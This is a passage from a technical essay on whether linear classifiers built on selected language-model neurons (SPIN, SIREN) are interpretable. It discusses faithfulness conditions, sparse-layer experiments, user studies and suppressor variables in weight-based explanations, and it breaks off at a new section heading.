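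This supports part of the case for SPIN, because a linear rule that produces the label is better evidence about the decision than a second model that imitates it. But the inputs in Rudin's court and credit examples have names. For photographs, where a single pixel means very little, Rudin recommends a network that compares parts of the picture with parts of training images and adds up the similarities to choose a label. To identify a bird's species, it might match the bird's head to the head of a known clay-coloured sparrow. A person can look at both heads and judge the match, but SPIN's selected neurons don't come with similar images to compare.

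### Text classifiers that see only the words they cite

For text, a designer can use words as the meaningful parts. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) built a system called FRESH that does this, described in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*. They first train a model on whole texts and use it only to score each word's importance. A simple procedure then keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous passage, up to a fixed share of the text. Finally, they train a separate classifier that sees only these extracts.

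An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model reached its output. The extract is faithful by construction in one respect, because the final classifier can't have used any words outside it. This is true no matter how complicated that classifier is, and even if the importance scores misrepresent the first model.

Classifiers given only part of the text lose varying amounts of accuracy. On long film reviews, F1 was 0.94 with 30% of the text and 0.95 with all of it. On single sentences from reviews, using only 20% of the words lowered F1 from 0.90 to 0.81.

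The word-picker is still opaque, though. Jain and colleagues concede that they can't readily say why it selects a particular extract, and that they don't clearly understand how the final classifier uses it. This matters because the picker processes the whole text, so it could classify the review itself and use the extract to encode the result. For example, if it kept only the word "the" from every positive review and only the word "a" from every negative one, the final classifier would do very well and the extracts would be perfectly faithful, even though "the" is no reason to call a review positive.

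The design of FRESH allows this, since the model that scores the words has itself learned to predict the label. Jain and colleagues have some evidence that it isn't happening on a large scale. When they gave people continuous extracts chosen from 100 film reviews, the readers got 92% of the labels right. With random passages of the same length, the figure was 84%, so the chosen extracts were somewhat better.

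SPIN's final rule is faithful by construction in the same limited way. It can use only the selected neurons. But the language model, which takes the place of the word-picker, gives the rule numbers instead of words. Each neuron's value can combine information from many words, so knowing that the rule used 48 neurons doesn't narrow down which parts of the review mattered.

### Five conditions from Guide Labs

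*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) gives a more demanding definition, with five conditions for inherent interpretability. The paper comes from Guide Labs, which has an interest in how people define the term because it builds language models designed to meet these conditions. The conditions are still useful because each addresses a different way an explanation can fail. They apply to attributions, which here means any division of an output among inputs or internal variables. The small classifier from earlier, with a weight of 3.0 on neuron A and −1.5 on neuron B, can illustrate most of them.

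*Nativeness* means that the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output. Neuron A qualifies because the rule multiplies its value by 3.0 when computing the logit. If another program generated the sentence "the reviewer loved the film" from the result, that sentence would not qualify, even if it were true.

*Agreement* means that the explanation correctly predicts the effect of changing a variable. A's weight implies that raising its value from 0.5 to 0.7 will add 0.6 to the logit, and rerunning the rule gives exactly that. (The definition allows a stated margin of error, but a linear rule doesn't need one.) This works only for changes to the numbers the rule receives. If a researcher instead raised A by the same amount inside the language model, and B, in a later layer, rose by 0.3 as a result, the logit would rise by 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15. The weights describe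 the final rule correctly, but they don't predict the effect of changing a neuron in the network.

*Validity* means that the change is of a kind that occurred in the training data. Setting B to zero would raise the logit from 0.5 to 1.7. But if B's average never fell below 0.6 in any training review, the rule was not trained on any review with B at zero. The calculation would still be correct, but such a review may not exist. Madsen and colleagues count a change to an internal variable as valid if it stays within the range of values seen in the data.

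*Interpretation* means that the human description of a variable is accurate. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Its numerical contribution can be exactly right even though its label is incomplete. If a program for screening job applications used that variable, a person who read "sports: +0.8" would not know that gender had affected the score.

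*Coverage* means that the variables in the explanation account for at least a stated share of the prediction, with any remainder reported. Suppose a logit of 4.0 breaks down into 0.3 from named concepts and 3.7 from an unnamed remainder. The sum is exact, but the concepts explain very little of the logit. A neuron-selection classifier can have the same problem, even though it lists each neuron's contribution separately. If people could describe only 10 of its 48 neurons, the other 38 would be a remainder in practice.

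Madsen and colleagues call the first three conditions causal faithfulness and the other two semantic faithfulness. A linear rule over neurons can do well on the causal conditions, at least if the changes are made to its own inputs. The semantic conditions depend on what the neurons mean, so the form of the rule doesn't help satisfy them.

### Four hard cases

A credit scorecard is about as clear a case of an interpretable model as there is. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models with logistic regression and, as Lipton notes, cites interpretability as a reason. The inputs include debt ratio, late payments and the average age of a person's accounts. Here is an invented version with five items:

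| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| No late payments in two years | +3 |
| Debt below 30% of credit limit | +2 |
| Accounts more than five years old on average | +2 |
| At least three accounts in good standing | +1 |
| More than two credit applications in six months | −2 |

The bank approves anyone with at least 4 points. Suppose an applicant has no late payments, high debt, accounts that average seven years old, two accounts in good standing and three recent applications. The total is 3 + 0 + 2 + 0 − 2 = 3, so the bank refuses. Anyone can check the sum, say what each item means and see that one fewer recent application would have changed the decision.

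The points may still predict default poorly. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) distinguish explaining a model from showing that it is accurate, and accept that a person can fully explain a model that is wrong about the world.

At ten seconds per term, labeling one review by hand with a linear rule of 9,000 terms, about the size of SPIN's most accurate version on GPT2-XL, would take 25 hours. Merry and colleagues discuss almost the same case, a regression with 10,000 inputs. They require an explanation of every part of a model and of how the parts combine. Each part is easy to explain, since each input adds a fixed amount per unit. But saying that all 10,000 amounts add up only repeats that the model is linear, which explains nothing to most audiences.

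They do suggest a possible solution, which is to sort the inputs into meaningful groups. Their worked example is PREDICT, a model of heart-disease risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. They organise its 12 predictors into four groups, such as demographics and treatment effects, and then explain how the groups combine. Grouping 9,000 neurons by layer wouldn't help a reader much, because it would only show, for example, that layer 30 added 0.9 to the logit. A better grouping would require knowing what the neurons mean.

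Even algorithmic transparency is weaker for this rule than it seems. With as many as 9,000 neurons as inputs, it is more likely that some weighted sum of them separates the training reviews perfectly. If one does, the loss has no minimum, because SPIN's final formula doesn't penalise large weights, and the weights would keep growing until the software stopped.

A short rule over unnamed variables has the opposite problem:

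z = 3.0x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.2

A person given x₁ and x₂ can work out the label in seconds, but can't do so from the review alone and doesn't know what x₁ measures. The rule is therefore simulatable from its two inputs but not decomposable. If x₁ were the number of compliments in the review and x₂ the number of complaints, the rule would be as clear as the scorecard, even though the arithmetic would be the same.

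The last case is shorter still. Suppose a huge neural network reads the review and outputs a verdict v, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The final rule is

z = 10v − 5

The rule has one input and one weight, and everybody understands what v stands for. But it does not explain why the review got its label, because the network had already computed the label before the rule ran.

Several of the definitions do not clearly exclude this rule. If v counts as the input, the rule is simulatable, and users can predict its output every time. It also seems to meet the Guide Labs conditions, because the logit is computed from v, changing v from 0 to 1 raises the logit by exactly 10, both values occur in training, and v accounts for the entire prediction. Madsen and colleagues say a concept is something a suitably informed person can recognise in a text, and people can recognise a positive review.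 If the network is accurate, "positive review" is a good description of v.

Madsen and colleagues state that inherent interpretability is a guarantee about particular attributions and doesn't require a person to understand the entire model. That's fair, but a model can then meet the definition while the most obvious question about it remains unanswered.

The definitions work better if the review counts as the input. A person would then have to work through the network as well as the rule, so the classifier would not be simulatable. Merry and colleagues would also require an explanation of every step from the review to the label. Anyone who claims a classifier is interpretable should therefore specify where the model begins. The SPIN classifier that people use starts with text and runs it through the network before applying the linear rule to the pooled neurons.

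Real classifiers can come close to this case. In a fine-tuned network, like the BERT that Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues used, a few neurons near the output can already encode the network's classification. A very short rule can therefore be a sign that the network computed nearly all of the answer before the rule was applied.

### The argument for neuron-selection classifiers

The SPIN paper doesn't set out a full argument from its linear rule to its claim of interpretability. A reasonable reconstruction has four premises and a conclusion:

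1. The rule is an exact sum of contributions, one from each neuron.
2. The terms are few enough for a person to grasp.
3. A large weight marks a neuron that carries the concept, such as positive sentiment.
4. Each neuron has a stable meaning that people can name.
5. So a person can see why a text got its label.

Jiao and colleagues rely on something like premise 1 when they keep the final step linear, and on premise 3 when they select neurons by weight. They also say that joining the neurons leaves the knowledge in each one unchanged, but this helps a reader only if premise 4 is true, because otherwise the reader can't tell what that knowledge is.

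The argument's conclusion can be false even if all four premises are true. For example, it is false for the rule z = 10v − 5, which satisfies every premise. The rule is an exact sum with a single term, its large weight is on a variable that carries the concept, and that variable has a clear and stable name. For the conclusion to follow, the neurons would also have to stand for something simpler than the label itself, such as praise for the acting or a complaint about the length.

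Premises 2, 3 and 4 depend on evidence about people and networks, but premise 1 can be checked with algebra. Premise 1 is true for a linear rule because the contributions and the bias add up exactly to the logit. The reader therefore knows that the parts of a linear rule add. Merry and colleagues point out that knowing what two parts do separately isn't enough, since a model might add them, multiply them or let one change the effect of the other.

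The sum is exact for the logit but not for the probability. In the small classifier, neuron A contributes 1.5 to the logit, raising it from −1.0 to 0.5 and the probability from 0.27 to 0.62. If the other neurons had already brought the logit to 3.0, the same contribution would raise the probability from 0.95 to 0.99.

The contributions also depend on the chosen reference. Measured from zero, A contributes +1.5 and B −1.2, and the bias adds 0.2. If the average review has A at 0.4 and B at 0.9, its logit is 0.05. Measured from that average, A contributes 3.0 × (0.5 − 0.4) = +0.3 and B contributes −1.5 × (0.8 − 0.9) = +0.15, on top of that 0.05. Both accounts add up to exactly 0.5, so a reader can't use exactness to choose between them. Yet B counts against a positive label when measured from zero and in favour of one when measured from the average, because this review has slightly less of B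 than usual.

For a perceptron with a hidden layer, like the one in SIREN, premise 1 is false. For example, suppose a single hidden unit gives the logit 2 × ReLU(A + B − 1), and neurons A and B both have a value of 0.8. The logit is 1.2, and setting either neuron to zero reduces it to 0. If a neuron's contribution is how much the logit drops when that neuron is set to zero, the two contributions add up to 2.4, twice the actual logit.

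For small changes around any one text, a ReLU network such as the perceptron behaves like a linear rule. Near these values, the logit is exactly 2A + 2B − 2, which can be read as contributions of 1.6 from A, 1.6 from B and −2 from the constant. But the formula predicts that removing A will lower the logit by 1.6, and the true drop is 1.2, so it fails the agreement condition for any change that large.

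People can still divide the 1.2 between the neurons, for instance by giving each 0.6, but they need a separate rule for sharing the credit, which makes the result a post-hoc explanation. SIREN's perceptron is also much larger than this example. With 571 selected neurons and 64 hidden units, the smallest number in the team's search, the first step alone would have 36,544 weights. SIREN's output isn't a simple sum of contributions from its neurons, so it can't be called interpretable on that ground, whatever the neurons mean.

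## How few neurons a person can follow

The second premise of the argument for neuron-selection classifiers is that the rule has few enough terms for a person to grasp. Selecting a small percentage of the neurons doesn't guarantee this. The 3% of GPT2-XL's neurons that SPIN uses comes to about 9,000 terms, while 1% of the 2,048 values in the last layer of ResNet-50 is about 20.

### The price of a short rule

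In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when its rule gets shorter. They took trained networks and replaced only the final linear layer, which turns the network's last list of values into labels. They call these values deep features. Each one is a neuron in the sense used here, but they all come from a single layer.

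They trained the new layer with an elastic-net penalty, which mixes the L1 and L2 penalties:

λ [ ((1 − α)/2) Σⱼ wⱼ² + α Σⱼ |wⱼ| ]

Here α sets the mix of penalties and λ sets their overall strength. They started with λ so high that every weight was zero, then lowered it in 100 steps and kept the classifier from each step, ending with one that used nearly all the neurons. They chose the sparsest classifier whose accuracy on validation data was within 5% of the best.

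On ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, each class has its own weighted sum. The network gets 74.03% of images right with the standard layer, which uses 2,048 terms per class, and 72.24% with a sparse layer that uses 20 to 30. On SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, the sparse layer lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 91.51% to 90.37%. For a classifier that detects insults in online comments, it raised accuracy from 72.72% to 77.14%.

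These losses are similar to the 1.2 points that SPIN loses on GPT2-XL when it uses 48 neurons instead of about 9,000. However, all of these networks had already learned the task they were tested on, and that training had fitted their last features to the labels, so SPIN's result is better evidence about frozen language models.

The number of terms per class can understate how much a reader has to check. On ImageNet, with 20 terms for each of 1,000 classes, the layer has about 20,000 weights. A reader can see what counts in favour of "quill" from 20 of them, but needs all 20,000 to check that "quill" beat every other class. When a classifier has only two labels, the reader has to check just one sum.

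More recent image classifiers use as few as five features per class. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) uses only 50 features in total and makes every weight 0 or 1, so a class's score is the sum of its five features. It chooses the features and assigns them to classes in one optimisation problem, then trains the network further with the assignments fixed, which lets the features adapt to the rule. A follow-up, *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), also requires many pairs of similar classes to share four of their five features. The table gives their ImageNet results with ResNet-50.

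| Rule | Features per class | Features in total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard layer | 2,048 | 2,048 | 76.1% |
| Wong and colleagues' method, limited to five | 5 | 1,627 | 58.0% |
| QPM | 5 | 50 | 74.2% |
| CHiQPM | 5 | 50 | 75.3% |

A five-term rule on the original features loses 18 points of accuracy, and retraining the network recovers almost all of them. SPIN leaves the network frozen, so it can't recover accuracy this way, but telling two labels apart is much easier than telling 1,000 apart.

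Retraining can also make a single feature encode the classifier's whole decision, as v does in the rule z = 10v − 5. QPM's small number of features is meant to prevent this. With 50 features and 1,000 classes, each feature serves 100 classes on average, so it can't just detect one of them. This safeguard isn't available for sentiment, which has only two labels, so any rule with two or more neurons has at least as many neurons as labels.

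When the safeguard works, a short rule can help people anticipate mistakes. In one QPM classifier, Rottweilers and Dobermans share every feature except one, which responds to the head. When a photograph didn't show a Doberman's head, the classifier mistook the dog for a Rottweiler, an error that someone who had read the rule could have predicted.

### Reading only the largest weights

A person with a rule of 9,000 terms might read only the ten largest weights and hope that they explain most decisions. Wong and colleagues tested this idea by keeping the k largest weights and setting the others to zero. They also tried removing the k largest and keeping the rest. The table shows the resulting accuracy, in percent. Guessing would get about 50% on the two text tasks, 10% on Places-10 (photographs of ten kinds of scene) and 0.1% on ImageNet.

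| Task | Layer | k | Top k only | Without the top k | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST sentiment | Dense | 5 | 53.10 | 91.28 | 91.51 |
| SST sentiment | Sparse | 5 | 90.37 | 50.92 | 90.37 |
| Toxic comments | Dense | 5 | 55.35 | 57.87 | 83.33 |
| Toxic comments | Sparse | 5 | 82.33 | 50.00 | 82.47 |
| ImageNet | Dense | 10 | 58.46 | 55.22 | 74.03 |
| ImageNet | Sparse | 10 | 69.78 | 10.84 | 72.24 |
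| Places-10 | Dense | 10 | 83.60 | 81.20 | 83.30 |
| Places-10 | Sparse | 10 | 77.40 | 10.00 | 77.40 |

On SST, the five largest weights of the dense rule are nearly useless on their own, and removing them hardly changes the accuracy. In the sparse rule, the top five account for all of the accuracy. Reading the top five weights would therefore show a person how the sparse rule classifies, but almost nothing about how the dense rule does.

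This can happen because many small terms can outweigh a few large ones. Suppose a dense rule has five neurons with a weight of 0.30 and 200 with a weight of 0.05. If each of the five is 0.1 higher on positive reviews than on negative ones, they raise the logit by 5 × 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.15. If each of the 200 is 0.5 higher, they raise it by 200 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 5. The five neurons with the largest weights then account for about 3% of the total increase.

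The test probably understates how useful the top features are. For several of the comment classifiers, the shortened rule scored exactly 50.00% on a test set with equal numbers of both labels. It probably gave every comment the same label, because removing most of the terms had pushed all the scores to one side of the threshold. Retraining the rule on those five features might have worked much better, as it does in SPIN. But a person reading the weights of a finished rule doesn't retrain it, so the warning about dense rules still applies.

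Both rules had exceptions. On Places-10, the dense rule's top ten features were enough by themselves, although the remaining features did nearly as well. For comments labelled "severe toxic", the sparse rule fell from 67.57% to 50.00% with only its top five features.

SPIN trains its final rule without a penalty, so the formula does not concentrate the rule's weight on a few neurons. Explaining a SPIN classifier by its ten largest weights therefore requires first checking that those ten reproduce most of its labels.

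### Guessing which image the model prefers

Wong and colleagues also tested whether sparse rules help people predict what a model will do. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them five features that the model used to recognise a class of object, without naming the class. For each feature, the workers saw its weight and a computer-generated picture of what it responds to. They then chose which of three photographs best matched the five pictures. The correct answer was the photograph that the model gave the highest probability of belonging to the class.

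Each type of layer had 1,000 tasks covering 100 classes, and up to five workers did each task. Their combined answers were right 63.02% of the time with the sparse layer but only 35.61% with the dense layer, barely better than the 33.33% expected from guessing. The sparse layer also helped when the photograph the model scored highest for a class didn't show that class. Workers were then right 57.33% of the time, compared with 30.64% for the dense layer, so they were predicting the model's behaviour and not just recognising the object.

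But the workers in this experiment didn't have to follow a whole rule. The sparse layer used about 39 features per class on average, and workers saw five of them, chosen at random from those with substantial weights. They didn't see the features' values on each photograph or add anything up. The three photographs were also far apart in the model's ranking. If the test set had 50,000 images, the correct one came from the top five or so, another ranked between 500th and 1,000th, and the third between 2,500th and 5,000th.

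The top-k test also makes the comparison with the dense layer less surprising. In the type of network used here, keeping only the ten largest weights of the dense rule gave 28.99% accuracy, compared with 61.23% for the full rule. Even someone who understood five dense features perfectly would have had little information to work with. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a few terms from a sparse rule are more informative than a few from a dense one, but it doesn't show that people can follow 39 terms.

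Making the features recognisable reduced accuracy far more than making the rule short did. To get pictures that people could recognise, the researchers used an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on images altered to make it misclassify them. With its sparse layer, this network classified 57.65% of test images correctly, compared with 72.24% for the ordinary network with its own sparse layer.

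### A fault in a toxicity classifier

The best evidence that short rules are useful comes from two BERT models that flag toxic comments. Earlier researchers had found that one, Toxic-BERT, treated mentions of identity groups as a sign of toxicity. They needed comments labelled by identity group to measure this. They then trained the other model, Debiased-BERT, to remove the problem.

Wong and colleagues gave both models sparse layers and listed the words that most affected each selected feature. In Toxic-BERT, 27% of the words listed for features that detect toxicity referred to nationalities, religions or sexual identities. In the dense layer, such words made up only 7.5% of those listed for the ten features with the largest weights, so the bias was harder to see.

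Debiased-BERT no longer relied on these words as evidence of toxicity, but the sparse layer showed that it had overcorrected and now treated them as evidence that a comment was non-toxic. Identity words made up 43% of the words listed for features that detect non-toxic comments. To check this, the researchers added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the model had labelled correctly, and the label changed to non-toxic 74.4% of the time. With the original dense layer, the label changed 62.2% of the time, so the fault wasn't just a product of the sparse layer.

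The short rule was successful because it led people to a fault they could confirm by experiment. The rule picked out the features, but the word lists came from LIME, a post-hoc method that fits a simple model to estimate how much each word affects a value. Without those lists, the researchers would have had a few neurons with large weights and wouldn't have known what they responded to.

### Two inputs and eight inputs

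Even a simple rule with familiar inputs can be hard to use. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. In the first experiment, the model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some people saw its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave essentially the same prediction, so the groups differed only in how the model was presented.

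People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, even compared with those who saw no weights. The researchers found this second result in an analysis they hadn't planned, but it appeared again in their second experiment, which used lower prices.

The researchers also tested whether seeing the weights helps people notice mistakes. They included a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. Many would expect the opposite, since the weights show exactly why the price is too high.

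The likely reason is that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer put them at a disadvantage. The disadvantage reappeared in the fourth experiment, but a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms removed it. Both fixes are easy to copy. For example, someone checking a text classifier could read the review and choose a label before looking at the neurons.

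Seeing the weights didn't make people follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments either, although following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) similarly reports that, on another task, the number of features in an explanation had no detectable effect on whether people could tell which of two models was more accurate.

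Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested members of the public on one kind of model, and note that experts or other tasks might give different results. They also point out that the weights helped them design the three-bathroom apartment, because they could see that the model valued bathrooms too highly. An engineer with time to study a rule may benefit from it much more than someone with a minute per decision.

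### How many terms are too many

These experiments don't establish an exact limit, but other studies suggest that people begin to struggle well before 48 terms. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed 125 people explanations of image classifiers that used named concepts such as "bed" and "lamp". People correctly recognised 71.7% of the concepts present in an image when they were given 8 concepts, and 56.8% when they were given 32. Most wanted no more than 32, and according to *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), the largest group preferred fewer than 16.

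Even eight concepts helped only a little. People who saw them predicted the model's output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for people who saw example images instead, and results varied widely from person to person. Other researchers have set much looser limits. The experiment in *Clarity* (2026) capped the number of concepts at 70 to avoid overwhelming people.

How easily a person can follow a calculation depends on its type as well as its length. For *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues collected 334 responses to an online quiz about short formulas. They scored each kind of formula out of 100 by multiplying the share of correct answers by people's confidence, then estimated how its parts affected the score. They estimated that adding a weighted input lowers the score by about 1.8 points, because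 it adds four symbols, two of which are operations. Applying a function such as a sine or square root lowers it by about 4.1, and placing one such function directly inside another lowers it by a further 4.5.

This favours SPIN's weighted sum over SIREN's perceptron, which applies one nonlinearity after another. But the quiz didn't include ReLU, which is easier to work out than a sine. The estimate also can't apply to long rules, since 48 weighted inputs would take 86 points off a starting score of 79.

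Counting terms may be the wrong way to measure a rule's simplicity. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (2026) instead counts the concepts a person has to think about, because people reason with concepts and not with arbitrary features. The two counts can differ widely. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) split the features of QPM classifiers into the separate patterns that each feature responds to. On ImageNet they found an average of 4.9 patterns per feature, so a rule with five terms can involve about 25 patterns.

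The SPIN and SIREN papers report no study with people, so there is no direct evidence that anyone can follow either classifier. The 48-neuron version of SPIN is the most promising candidate, but it has six times as many terms as the apartment model that people found hardest to predict, and none of its inputs has a name. Researchers could start with an experiment like the one with photographs. They could show people a few of the 48 neurons, with their weights and the passages that activate them most, and ask which of three new reviews the classifier scores highest.

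## What a large weight shows about a neuron

A neuron can have a large influence on a classifier's output without carrying any information about the label. Yet someone reading a 48-neuron rule will probably look at the largest weights first, which makes sense only if a large weight marks a neuron that carries the concept, such as positive sentiment. This is the third premise of the argument for neuron-selection classifiers, and Jiao and colleagues rely on it when they choose neurons. They write that larger weights "signify a greater influence on the model's output", and conclude that the neurons with these weights are the most relevant to the task.

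### A neuron that only cancels noise

Suppose positive reviews contain more praise than negative ones, and some reviews of both kinds are emphatic, with capitals and exclamation marks. Neuron P's value is the sum of praise and emphasis, while neuron E responds only to emphasis. The table shows four equally common kinds of review, with praise and emphasis each set to 0 or 2.

| Review | Praise | Emphasis | P | E | P − E |
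|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, calm | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Positive, emphatic | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Negative, calm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative, emphatic | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

P has the same value for a calm positive review and an emphatic negative one, so a classifier that uses only P gets at most 75% right. A classifier that uses only E can do no better than guess, because E takes the same values in positive and negative reviews. Together they classify every review correctly:

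z = P − E − 1

The weights are 1 and −1, so P and E rank as equally important by absolute weight. But E carries no information about the label. It is a suppressor, a variable that gets weight because it cancels noise in another variable. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use the same arithmetic to show why weights don't reliably indicate which inputs carry the signal.

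A suppressor can also have the larger weight. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives the weights for any strength of signal and noise. If P equals a × praise + d × emphasis, and E equals e × emphasis, the rule that recovers praise exactly has weights of 1/a on P and −d/(ae) on E. If E responded to emphasis a tenth as strongly as it does in the table, its weight would be −10, ten times the size of P's.

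They also describe a hypothetical medical case in which a marker in the body reveals a disease. The marker's normal level differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A good linear model subtracts the normal level for each sex and so gives sex a substantial weight. A doctor who reads the weights could wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

A suppressor, an input that doesn't carry the label, can get weight even when its noise only partly matches the noise in the informative input. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the best linear rule for two such inputs. The suppressor's weight divided by the informative input's weight is −c × s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs and s₁ and s₂ are the spreads of that noise. With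 a correlation of 0.5 and equal spreads, the suppressor's weight is half the size of the informative input's. It is zero only if the correlation is zero, which is unlikely for many pairs of neurons in a transformer. Each layer adds to the hidden state from the layer below, so neighbouring layers share much of their content.

An L1 penalty doesn't reliably exclude suppressors. Wilming, Budding and colleagues point out that even a sparse rule may need them to reach the best accuracy. This complicates one of Jiao and colleagues' reasons for selecting neurons, that unrelated neurons add noise. E is unrelated to the label, but leaving it out puts the noise back and lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%.

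Combining neurons from several layers in one probe can even give a neuron's weight the wrong sign. Suppose a neuron in layer 20 equals praise plus emphasis, and one in layer 21 equals praise plus twice the emphasis. Doubling the layer-20 neuron and subtracting the layer-21 neuron leaves only the praise. The layer-21 neuron therefore gets a weight of −1, even though its values are higher on average in positive reviews. In a probe built only from layer 21, it could easily have had a positive weight.

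### Covariance with the output

Haufe and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2014, for linear models of brain recordings. Instead of looking at the weight on a neuron, they looked at how the neuron's value changes as the model's output changes. For each neuron, this means fitting a line that predicts its value from the logit:

xⱼ = aⱼz + constant + error

The slope that fits best is aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, z)/Var(z). The covariance, Cov, measures how far two variables tend to rise and fall together, and the variance, Var, is a variable's covariance with itself. Var(z) is the same for every neuron, so only the covariance matters for comparing them. Since the logit is a weighted sum of the neurons, the covariance splits into one term for each:

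Cov(xⱼ, z) = w₁Cov(xⱼ, x₁) + w₂Cov(xⱼ, x₂) + … + wₙCov(xⱼ, xₙ)

A neuron's own weight appears in only one of these terms. The others come from the neurons it is correlated with. In the example, P has a variance of 2, E has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1, so

Cov(P, z) = 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1

Cov(E, z) = 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0

The suppressor's covariance is zero, as it should be. Researchers call the list of weights the filter, which describes how to extract the signal from the neurons, and the list of covariances the pattern, which describes how the signal shows up in those neurons.

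The pattern is closely related to a much simpler measure, the difference between a neuron's average values in the two classes. This difference is 2 for P, which averages 3 in positive reviews and 1 in negative ones, and 0 for E, which averages 1 in both. Gjølbye and colleagues show that the pattern is exactly this difference when the linear classifier is fitted by linear discriminant analysis, a standard method, with no penalty on the weights.

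Penalties matter because the suppressor's covariance with the logit is zero only if the rule cancels all the noise. If a penalty shrank E's weight from −1 to −0.5, that covariance would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. E would then seem to carry some of the signal, when the covariance comes from emphasis left in the logit. Using the true labels instead of the logit would avoid this, because E has zero covariance with the labels whatever the rule is. But Gjølbye and colleagues object that this would explain the task rather than the model. If the classifier's score rises with emphasis, an explanation of the classifier should include that.

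The pattern can also have a large value for a neuron that the rule doesn't use. If the layer contained an exact copy of P and the L1 penalty gave it a weight of zero, the copy's covariance with the logit would still be 1. It's therefore better to explain a classifier by showing both the weight and the covariance of each neuron, since a large weight with no covariance suggests a suppressor and the reverse suggests a duplicate.

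### In defence of the weight

E's weight is arguably correct, since raising E by 1 while P stays the same lowers the logit by 1, and the classifier needs E. Wilming, Budding and colleagues distinguish importance as influence on the model's decisions from importance as a statistical relation to the target. E is important only in the first sense. They argue that an explanation should call an input important only if it is statistically related to the target. This seems too strict for an engineer checking the classifier, because a description that left out E would omit half of the rule.

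The weight shows how the classifier uses the neuron's value, but it isn't evidence of what the neuron represents. E tracks emphasis and has a weight of −1, yet emphatic reviews don't get lower scores, because adding exclamation marks to a review raises P and E by the same amount and leaves the logit unchanged. The weight predicts the effect of changing E alone, but a change to the text usually affects many neurons at once.

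SPIN's weights therefore support the claim about influence on the output but not the claim about relevance to the task. Plotting a neuron's values for positive and negative reviews is an easy way to check relevance, because the two distributions are identical for a suppressor like E. Jiao and colleagues plot some top-ranked neurons in GPT2-XL this way. The same check would be practical for all 48 neurons in the shortest version of SPIN, and a computer could run it on all 9,000 in the most accurate version.

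### Weights depend on the scale of the values

If all of a neuron's values were ten times as large, a weight one tenth the size would produce the same predictions. Weights are therefore comparable only if the neurons' values vary by similar amounts. Suppose one layer has three neurons with nonzero weights. The spread in the table is the standard deviation, roughly how far a neuron's value typically is from its average, and the last column is the weight multiplied by the spread.

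| Neuron | Weight | Share of weight | Spread | Typical effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.3 | 8.6% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| G | 3.0 | 85.7% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| H | 0.2 | 5.7% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

F typically moves the logit twice as much as G. But with a threshold of η = 0.8, SPIN would keep only G, because G has more than 80% of the total weight.

The usual solution is to standardise each neuron's values before training by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. The SPIN paper doesn't describe this step. It does describe normalising the weights "to enhance fair selection", but this divides every weight in a layer by the same total, so G would still rank above F.

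Without standardisation, the L1 penalty and the ranking have opposite biases. A neuron with small values needs a large weight to have any effect, and the penalty increases with the size of the weight, so it tends to remove such neurons. Any that remain rank too high because their weights are large. Multiplying each weight by the neuron's spread would correct the ranking but wouldn't restore the neurons that the penalty had removed.

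The covariance and the difference of class means also depend on scale, but in the other direction. If a neuron's values were ten times as large, its weight would shrink to a tenth, while its covariance with the logit and its difference of means would both be ten times as large. Dividing either measure by the neuron's spread removes this dependence. Dividing the covariance by the logit's spread as well gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

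Standardising doesn't remove suppressors. In the four reviews, E would still have a substantial negative weight because the rule would still have to subtract the emphasis.

### Correlated neurons and repeated samples

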